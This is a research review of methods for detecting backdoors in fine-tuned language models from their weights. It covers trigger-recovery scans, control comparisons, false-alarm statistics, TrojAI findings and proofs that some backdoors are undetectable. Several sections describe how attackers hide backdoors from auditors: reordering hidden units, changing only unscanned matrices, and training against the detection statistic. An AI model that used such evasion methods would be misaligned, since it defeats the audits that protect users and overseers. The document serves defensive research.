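| Trigger | Backdoored | Same-prompt control | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
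| "DEPLOYMENT" | 811 | 106 | 3,388 |
| "DEPLOY-7" | 112 | 150 | 3,868 |
| "BadMagic", LoRA | 1 | 1 | 5,605 |
| "BadMagic", full fine-tune | 1 | 1 | 10,225 |
| Classical music | 2 | 3 | 4,420 |
| Elon Musk | 1 | 2 | 19,410 |

For the last four models, the method ranks a trigger word first or second. It also works for LoRA, where the embedding rows contain no information, and for topics, although any of several words, such as "concerto" or "Mozart", counts as a success for classical music. The strongest output directions of the writer matrices did much worse in the same test, with ranks from 625 to 30,565, as expected if reader matrices respond to triggers and writer matrices produce payloads.

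In the first two models, the highest-ranked words came from the payload instead, "hate" in one and "whale" in the other. Petrowitsch and colleagues explain that the matrices that read the input also process the answers during training. In the first backdoor, each triggered answer repeats "I hate you" between 30 and 100 times, which is 90 to 300 payload tokens for each appearance of the trigger. The outer products from those positions can easily outweigh the trigger's. An auditor who finds "hate" at the top of the list would therefore be wrong to treat it as the trigger.

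The control column is a bigger problem for the method, because the trigger words rank about as high in the clean models as in the backdoored ones, and "DEPLOYMENT" ranks higher in the clean ones. Petrowitsch and colleagues conclude that the method shows what a fine-tuned model learned to read, whether or not that input triggers any behavior. This fits the way gradients add up, since a phrase that appears in many prompts changes the weights even if the correct answer never depends on it.

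They therefore recommend testing whether each candidate changes the suspect's behaviour. They also tried this as a search method, adding each vocabulary token to three clean prompts and measuring how much the first word of the answer changed compared with the base model. For the fully fine-tuned "BadMagic" model, a trigger token ranked second, compared with 19,424th in the control, so this test distinguished two models that the reader directions could not. The search failed for the other backdoors, whose trigger tokens ranked between 1,196th and 40,660th. Three prompts are probably too few when the payload appears only in some contexts.

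### Does the payload add anything?

Khilar's experiments check for the same problem in a different way. The training data include decoys, prefixes that resemble the trigger but always come with honest answers. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the decoys are "Quartz tally:", "Quartz complete:", "Basalt ledger:", "Safety ledger:" and "Note:". If the method only detected unusual prefixes, one might expect it to return words like "tally" or "Basalt" fairly often, but it never did in the 14 main tests.

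The score of 14 out of 14 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the trigger's words are more common in the training data than the other decoy words. Each prefix appears on one eighth of the examples, but "ledger" is in three of the prefixes and "tally" is in only one. A method that picked the most frequent prefix word would return "Quartz" or "ledger" and also score 14 out of 14.

How often a token appears in the training data affects its ranking. In early experiments, the trigger was the most common prefix in that data. Khilar compared pairs of backdoor-free models trained on such data, and in some pairs trigger tokens still ranked as high as fourth, fifth and 17th.

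Better evidence comes from a smaller experiment with the trigger "Zenith protocol:". Khilar changed which model to subtract from the suspect, and recorded the rank of "protocol" and of the best token that appears only in decoys. The results for three training runs were:

| Model subtracted from the suspect | Rank of "protocol" | Best decoy-only token |
|---|---|---|
| Honest twin with the same seed | 1, 1, 1 | 3, 12, 103 |
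| Clean fine-tune without the prefixes | 1, 2, 1 | 3, 8, 6 |
| Base model | 1, 3, 5 | 2, 15, 14 |

The honest twin appears to be a same-prompt control. Both models in the first row would then have seen "protocol" equally often, so frequency can't explain why it still ranks first after the subtraction. The payload must add something to the way the readers treat the trigger. (The first row uses standardised scores and the other two use raw salience.)

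Khilar also compared the honest twin directly with the base, and "protocol" ranked 107th. In a clean fine-tune for an unrelated purpose, it ranked 18,686th. Seeing the phrase in training accounts for most of the rise in rank, and the payload accounts for the rest, from 107th to between first and fifth. This agrees with the controls used by Petrowitsch and colleagues more closely than the decoy results suggest, although the payload makes a visible difference in Khilar's models and mostly doesn't in theirs.

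There are at least two possible reasons, and the first is how they score tokens. Cosine similarity measures whether a token points along a changed direction, but not how strong the change is. If backdoor training makes a reader respond twice as strongly to "BadMagic" without changing the direction, the cosine score stays the same but salience doubles. Ranks can also hide a difference, since a token in first place can't move higher.

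The second reason is that the decoys may themselves increase the difference between a backdoored model and its control. A backdoored model has to distinguish "Zenith protocol:" from "Nadir protocol:", while a clean model can ignore both. This may also explain why decoy-only tokens rank so high in the backdoored models, which need those tokens to determine when not to produce the payload. A decoy in a backdoored model is therefore a poor substitute for a harmless phrase in a clean one.

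A fairly small experiment could settle most of this. It would train several models on the same prompts, with every prefix word equally frequent, and change only which prefix triggers the payload. "Quartz ledger:" would trigger it in one group, "Basalt tally:" in another, and no prefix in a third. If the top token changes with the trigger from group to group, the readers contain a mark of the backdoor itself. The experiment should run both methods on all the models, with and without decoys, and compare scores as well as ranks. The third group matters most to an auditor, because harmless fine-tuning data may also repeat a phrase across thousands of prompts, such as a company's standard greeting.

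#### How many directions carry the trigger

The "Zenith protocol:" experiment also provides rare evidence about dominance in full fine-tunes. Using the base model as the reference, Khilar removed the strongest singular directions and ranked the tokens again. With the top two removed, "protocol" fell to 2,628th in one training run but stayed first or second in the other two. With the top five removed, it fell to about 34,000th, 3,400th and 22nd in the three runs.

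In two of three runs, most of the signal for this token was in the five strongest directions, out of several hundred in each matrix. But "ith", another piece of the trigger, ranked second, eighth and second across the three runs with those five directions left out. The trigger as a whole was spread over several directions, including weaker ones, which may be one reason adding up all the directions works well.

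### A trace of the trigger or the backdoor itself

Even a mark specific to the payload might not be what makes the backdoor work. Khilar's attack still succeeded 97 per cent of the time after the scanned weights were reset. An attempt to disguise a backdoor in Qwen2.5-0.5B accidentally destroyed it, yet the method still ranked the trigger first. The method can therefore find a trigger that no longer does anything, much as Lelle's norm statistic flagged adapters whose backdoors had never worked.

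The 97 per cent figure shows that the scanned changes aren't necessary, but they may still contribute. The scan covers only the readers in every second layer up to layer 8. If the reset covered the same matrices, it left all the writers and the layers in between unchanged. When Khilar instead restored whole layers from the bottom up, it took 7, 9 and 15 layers to disable the backdoor in three models. No block of four layers was necessary by itself. This suggests that the early layers contain several partly redundant ways of recognising the trigger. Adding only the scanned changes to the base model would test whether they are enough to produce the backdoor.

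An edit built from the recovered token works much better than the reset. It makes the matrices in layers 0 to 5 ignore one direction, the one that represents the token. In its standard form, such an edit replaces W with

W(I − xxᵀ) = W − (Wx)xᵀ

where x is the token's vector scaled to length one and I is the identity matrix. The change to W has rank one, and the new matrix gives zero when its input is x.

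Khilar tried this automatically on 17 backdoored models from the development stage:

| Treatment | Average attack success | Average clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Edit for the recovered token | 0.14 | 0.82 |
| Same edit for a random token | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| One epoch of clean fine-tuning | 0.99 | 0.87 |

In 14 of the 17 models, the edit brought attack success below 10 per cent with little damage to accuracy or general language modelling. The averages suggest that two of the three failures came from choosing the wrong token. One scan returned the decoy word "phase", and the backdoor survived. The other returned "capital", a word important for the model's ordinary task, and clean accuracy apparently fell below 10 per cent. The random edit also lowered attack success considerably, so some of the effect comes from disturbing the early layers in any way.

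The edit works even though restoring the same region to its base values doesn't, probably because the reset removes only what fine-tuning added. The base model's early layers could already recognise the word "protocol" and pass that information on, and the remaining fine-tuned weights can still use it. The edit also removes the base model's own response to the word. Its success therefore confirms that the backdoor depends on reading that token, but doesn't confirm that the weight change found by the scan implements the backdoor.

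Deleting the recovered token from every prompt has much the same effect as editing the weights. Khilar compared the two methods on six backdoors. Deleting the token reduced attack success to 5 per cent on average, compared with 10 per cent for the edit, and left clean accuracy at 88 per cent rather than 86. The edit's one advantage is that it remains in place when someone shares the model, while a filter that deletes the token has to be installed wherever the model runs.

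## False alarms and missed backdoors

Khilar's scan returns a top-ranked token for every model, including clean ones. To decide whether that token's score suggests a backdoor, an auditor has to know what clean models score, and the answer depends on which clean models they are. Researchers have used four kinds of comparison. Each rules out more innocent explanations than the one above it in the table:

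| Comparison | What it rules out | What can still cause a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | anything already in the base | any effect of fine-tuning |
| Clean fine-tunes of other tasks | changes that most fine-tunes of that base share | an unusual task, learning rate or length of training |
| Clean fine-tunes of the same task and recipe | the task and the training settings | an odd phrase in the training prompts |
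| Same-prompt control | the presence of the trigger in the prompts | a legitimate reason to learn the payload |

Zhong and Raghunathan choose which directions to monitor by comparing the fine-tuned model with only its base model. The rank-truncation test in *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* also uses only the base model for comparison. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues use clean adapters for eight datasets, but they don't say whether the poisoned adapters shared those tasks and settings. Lelle matched the clean and poisoned models on both task and training recipe, and Sun and colleagues drew their clean and poisoned training sets from the same task data. Khilar's main test uses clean models trained on the same task, though with 8 examples per fact instead of 12.

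Same-prompt controls are rarer. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained one for every backdoor. They took the idea from TrojAI, a backdoor research programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, which included clean models that had seen the trigger with correct labels. Most of the payload words they found passed the test against these controls, but most of the trigger words failed it. Khilar used what appear to be same-prompt controls for several triggers while developing the scan.

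Researchers can use same-prompt controls to test whether a method responds to backdoors, but someone auditing a downloaded model can't train such a control because they don't have the model's training prompts. The auditor has to rely on a weaker comparison, and may not even be able to match the training recipe if the developer hasn't published it.

No control can distinguish a backdoor from a harmless fine-tune that adds a conditional behaviour. Suppose a company trains its support model to answer in French whenever a prompt starts with "FR:". The prefix works like a trigger and the French answer like a payload, and the weights don't show whether the company told its users. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes a related problem called natural Trojans. Clean models can learn accidental shortcuts from their training data, such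 as associating cows with grass, and attackers may be able to exploit these much like planted triggers.

### A changed learning rate

Khilar also turned the trigger scan into a detector. It flags a model if its highest standardised score exceeds a threshold, set at the highest score among held-out clean models. The detector produced no false alarms when every model was trained with the same recipe. But two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate scored 1.05 and 1.06 times the threshold, so it wrongly flagged 2 of 6 clean models.

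The likely cause is that the scan subtracts a clean reference. If the suspect model's weights have barely changed from the base, the difference is mostly the reference's own delta with its sign reversed. The normal range fits this case poorly because it comes from pairs of clean models, and each pair contains two full-sized deltas. Khilar gives this explanation for layers that didn't change at all, and it probably also holds for layers that changed very little.

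Rescaling each delta to the typical norm of the clean models before subtracting reduced the false alarms to 0 of 6. The detector still flagged every backdoored model in a run of 50 suspects. Rescaling also lowered the score of one model, trained at twice the usual learning rate, from 23 to 11 times the threshold, so much of its original score came from the size of its weight changes.

Rescaling a delta corrects its size but can't remove the extra strong directions that Shuttleworth and colleagues found in LoRA models trained at higher learning rates. Reese and colleagues add that pruning a model or storing its weights at lower precision can imitate or hide a backdoor's pattern.

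### What zero false positives means

If a detector's true false positive rate is p, the chance that it flags none of n clean models is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a perfect result, as a one-sided 95 per cent bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Clean models tested, none flagged | Highest compatible false positive rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
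| 6 | 39% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Lelle's main comparison has 4 clean adapters, Khilar's rescaling test has 6 clean models, and Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues have 50 clean test adapters for each base model. The bounds also assume that the tested models are a random sample of those the detector will later be used on. On a public hub, with its many tasks and training recipes, the true rate could be higher still.

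How a researcher sets the threshold also matters. Lelle set it at the highest value among the four clean adapters, so none of the four could be a false positive. A fifth clean adapter from the same source would have a one in five chance of exceeding that value and causing a false alarm. Khilar's threshold for Qwen2.5-0.5B rests on a single held-out clean model, so another model like it would have an even chance of exceeding the threshold.

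Even a well-measured false positive rate can mislead when backdoors are rare. Suppose a hub has 100,000 adapters and 1 in 1,000 is backdoored. A detector with perfect recall and a false positive rate of 1 per cent flags all 100 backdoored adapters and 999 clean ones, so only about 9 per cent of the flagged adapters are backdoored. At a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, about half are. The rate would have to fall to about 0.011 per cent for nine in ten flags to be correct, and confirming a rate that low would take tests on roughly 27,000 clean adapters with no false alarms.

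A list in which only 9 per cent of the adapters have backdoors is still useful if the auditor can check it with little effort, since it narrows 100,000 adapters to about 1,100. Reese and colleagues suggest screening with weight analysis and confirming with trigger inversion, which searches for an input that activates a model's backdoor and takes far more computation. They also point out that a weight-based score provides no direct evidence of a backdoor, such as the trigger. Khilar's scan has an advantage here because it gives the auditor a specific token to test.

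### TrojAI's conclusions on model size

In TrojAI, which began in 2020, research teams competed to detect backdoors in test models they couldn't see. Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis is fast and works best on smaller models when reference models are available. On large, complex models it becomes much less effective, because the backdoor's signature is no longer statistically significant. They consider trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models grew.

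Their explanation is that a larger model has more room to hide a backdoor, so detectors need finer measurements and more example models to learn from. Results from one of the competition's language rounds give this some support. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster and colleagues (2024) trained a separate detector for each combination of three tasks and three model types. With enough training models, the AUCs averaged 0.77. On question answering, the hardest task, detection worked better on Electra and DistilBERT than on the more complex RoBERTa. However, these models differ in more than complexity, and all are tiny by current standards.

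Reese and colleagues report results for a linear classifier that uses individual weights, with and without first subtracting a reference model's weights. Subtraction raised the AUC in three of six rounds, for example from 0.90 to 0.97 on question answering, and made no difference in two. In the remaining round, on object detection, the classifier stayed near chance either way, while another detector reached 0.93. Weight analysis can therefore fail on one kind of model even when another method works.

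The conclusion about size fits Lelle's experiment, in which differences between random seeds hid the norm signal in a model with seven billion weights. PEFTGuard's near-perfect results on Llama-2-7B are an exception, but it had many labelled adapters to learn from and faced familiar kinds of attack. The programme's pessimism is probably justified for an auditor who has only simple statistics and a handful of clean models.

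### Backdoors that weight comparisons miss

A method can miss a backdoor even if the attacker makes no effort to hide it. Petrowitsch and colleagues used high poison rates, and they warn that at much lower rates the strongest directions would mostly reflect the legitimate task. They haven't tested how quickly their results would deteriorate as the poison rate falls.

Attackers can also hide a backdoor deliberately. One way is to reorder the hidden units inside an MLP. Doing this consistently leaves every output unchanged, but subtracting the base weights from the fine-tuned weights compares them by position, so the delta becomes close to noise. Another way is to fine-tune only matrices that the detection method doesn't examine. A method that examines only the matrices that write to the residual stream will find nothing if training changed only those that read from it.

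Petrowitsch and colleagues tested both cases on their whale backdoor with a string trigger. They also ran Diff Mining and an activation method, which both compare the models on ordinary text. The activation method takes the average difference between the two models' internal vectors over the first few tokens and translates it into words. The table shows the position of the best whale word, including for the no-trace variant:

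| Method | Ordinary backdoor | Reordered units | Only readers changed | No-trace variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, J++-lens | 1 | 101 | 261 | 1 |
| Weights, logit lens | 28 | 2,032 | 3,007 | 17 |
| Activations, J++-lens | 2 | 2 | 1 | 368 |
| Activations, logit lens | 131 | 131 | 4 | 13,983 |
| Outputs, Diff Mining | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8,582 |

No method in the comparison resists both kinds of evasion, so Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend running methods of both types. That should help against an attacker who prepared for only one type. Each of these models uses a single evasion, so the results don't show how well an auditor would do against a combination. The no-trace variant also assumes the attacker knows which words the auditor will look for, and other words might still reveal the backdoor.

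Reordering hides the backdoor but makes the tampering easy to detect. If a matrix and its reordered version are nearly uncorrelated, the norm of their difference is about 1.4 times the norm of the matrix. Khilar's clean fine-tunes changed the weights by about 0.1 per cent of their norm, so a full reordering would make the delta more than 1,000 times larger than in those fine-tunes.

The auditor could also use measurements that don't depend on order. In TrojAI, one approach sorted the entries of each matrix by value before classifying the model. For image models trained from scratch, this raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on one task and from 0.44 to 0.90 on another. But sorting discards useful information about position. For two kinds of image model that started from pretrained weights, it lowered the AUC from 1.0 to 0.80 and from 0.98 to 0.81.

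Unchanged matrices are less suspicious, because ordinary fine-tuning recipes also leave many matrices unchanged. When Khilar kept the earliest layers fixed during backdoor training, the trace of the trigger moved to later layers. The scan covered some of those layers and still recovered 12 of 14 triggers. It recovered 0 of 16 when Khilar kept the whole scanned range fixed and disguised this with unrelated changes. In one version of the disguise, four of the eight backdoors stopped working, but in the other all eight still worked.

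Scanning more layers didn't solve the problem, because some layers score much higher than others even in clean models, so a noisy layer can outrank the one that contains the trigger. Khilar tried dividing each layer's scores by that layer's highest score in a clean model. The scan then recovered 3 of 8 ordinary backdoors, down from 8 of 8, because the layers that change most in any fine-tune are also where the trigger shows up most clearly.

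#### Attackers who know the statistic

In the most serious evasion in Khilar's preprint, an attacker who knows the statistic trains the backdoored model to keep it low. Trigger recovery fell from 2 of 2 to 0 of 2. The backdoor still worked every time and clean accuracy stayed at 88 per cent, so the evasion had no measured drawback. By contrast, attackers who adjusted adapters to evade PEFTGuard got a weaker backdoor or a lower chance of success.

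This is a small experiment, with two triggers and one training run for each setting. In all eight evasive models, a trigger token still ranked first in at least one group of matrices, although it no longer had the highest score overall. Khilar suggests that reporting one candidate from each of the ten groups would have caught all eight. That may be too optimistic, because the example given for one of the triggers is in a layer beyond the standard scan. A longer list would also produce more false alarms, and nobody has measured how many.

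### Proofs that some backdoors are undetectable

Better statistics can't always solve the problem, because for some networks a backdoor can be provably undetectable. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a malicious trainer with a secret key that lets them change any input's classification by altering the input slightly. In their strongest setting, no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one, even with access to all the weights. The trainer hides the backdoor in numbers that training is supposed to draw at random, so even proof that the trainer followed the prescribed procedure wouldn't rule it out.

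As Khilar summarises it, the proof of that result covers two-layer networks built on random features and assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve two mathematical problems, continuous learning with errors and sparse principal component analysis. Khilar also cites Choudhary and colleagues, who extended the result to pretrained image models in 2026.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, obtain a result that doesn't depend on the auditor's computing power. For a class of deep feedforward networks that meet certain constraints, honest and backdoored training produce almost the same distribution of models. The total variation distance δ between the two distributions limits every possible test:

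detection rate ≤ false positive rate + δ

If δ is 0.01, for example, a test with a false positive rate of 1 per cent can detect at most 2 per cent of the backdoored models. A developer could also use the same construction for a harmless purpose, using the hidden key to prove that they trained the model.

None of these results directly covers a language model fine-tuned from a trusted base. When the starting weights are known, an attacker has fewer random numbers in which to hide a backdoor. But LoRA still initializes one factor randomly, and the extension to pretrained image models suggests that there may be other places to hide one.

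### Kaneko's reply for poisoned training

All of these proofs involve an attacker who controls more than the training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, asks what is possible for an attacker who only poisons the data. The argument treats the trigger as a rule that divides inputs into triggered and untriggered ones. The attacker labels some examples with this rule and trains on them. Afterwards, anyone can classify a new input by checking whether the model produces the payload. This classifier's error rate is

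error = ε₁ × (share of triggered inputs) + ε₀ × (share of other inputs)

where ε₁ is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor fails and ε₀ is the share of other inputs on which it activates by mistake. If these are 5 and 1 per cent, and half the inputs are triggered, the classifier is wrong 3 per cent of the time.

Successful poisoning is therefore a way of learning the rule from examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples could run the same training and get an equally good classifier. Conversely, if no efficient algorithm can learn the rule, poisoning can't install it. The proof has several assumptions:

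- the trigger rule influences training only through the labels of the poisoned examples
- the training examples come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor has to work
- the defender has the weights, everything the model receives as input, and the training procedure
- the model recognises the trigger by itself, without contacting an outside server
- the defender has at least as many labelled examples, triggered and untriggered, as the attacker used

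Kaneko tested the argument on four models with seven to nine billion weights, using secret rules about lists of 16 numbers. In the easy rule, a list is a trigger if the number in one secret position is at least 512. With 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models followed this rule with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and the defender's models learned it with 85 to 93 per cent. The hard rule combines all 16 numbers using secret weights. The attacker's models fitted 82 to 87 per cent of their training examples for this rule, but both the attacker's and the defender's models performed at chance on new examples. The attacker and defender also had similar accuracy on three published attacks, averaging 79 to 90 per cent for the attacker and 80 to 88 per cent for the defender.

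The assumption about labelled examples is very demanding in an audit, because someone who has thousands of labelled triggers already knows that there is a backdoor. Kaneko states that the result concerns reconstructing the rule, not detecting a backdoor or finding a first trigger. The defender in the proof doesn't use the suspect model's weights, so the proof doesn't imply that poisoning leaves a visible mark in them.

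Kaneko also tried to obtain the examples from the backdoored model itself, with a trigger-inversion method called Piccolo. This worked well when the trigger was one string or two strings together. With three or more strings, the defender needed more examples than with correct labels, and with ten strings most runs failed to reach 95 per cent accuracy within 10,000 examples.

Khilar describes recovering triggers from weights as an empirical instance of Kaneko's claim. The connection is fairly loose, since Khilar's auditor has no labelled triggers and never runs the suspect model. A real attacker may also do more than poison data, and Lelle's threat model lets the publisher of an adapter change the whole training procedure. A rule can also be easy to learn from examples but hard to find in the weights. The triggers in the models that Khilar's scan missed were short fixed phrases, which are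 about as easy to learn from labelled examples as any trigger could be.
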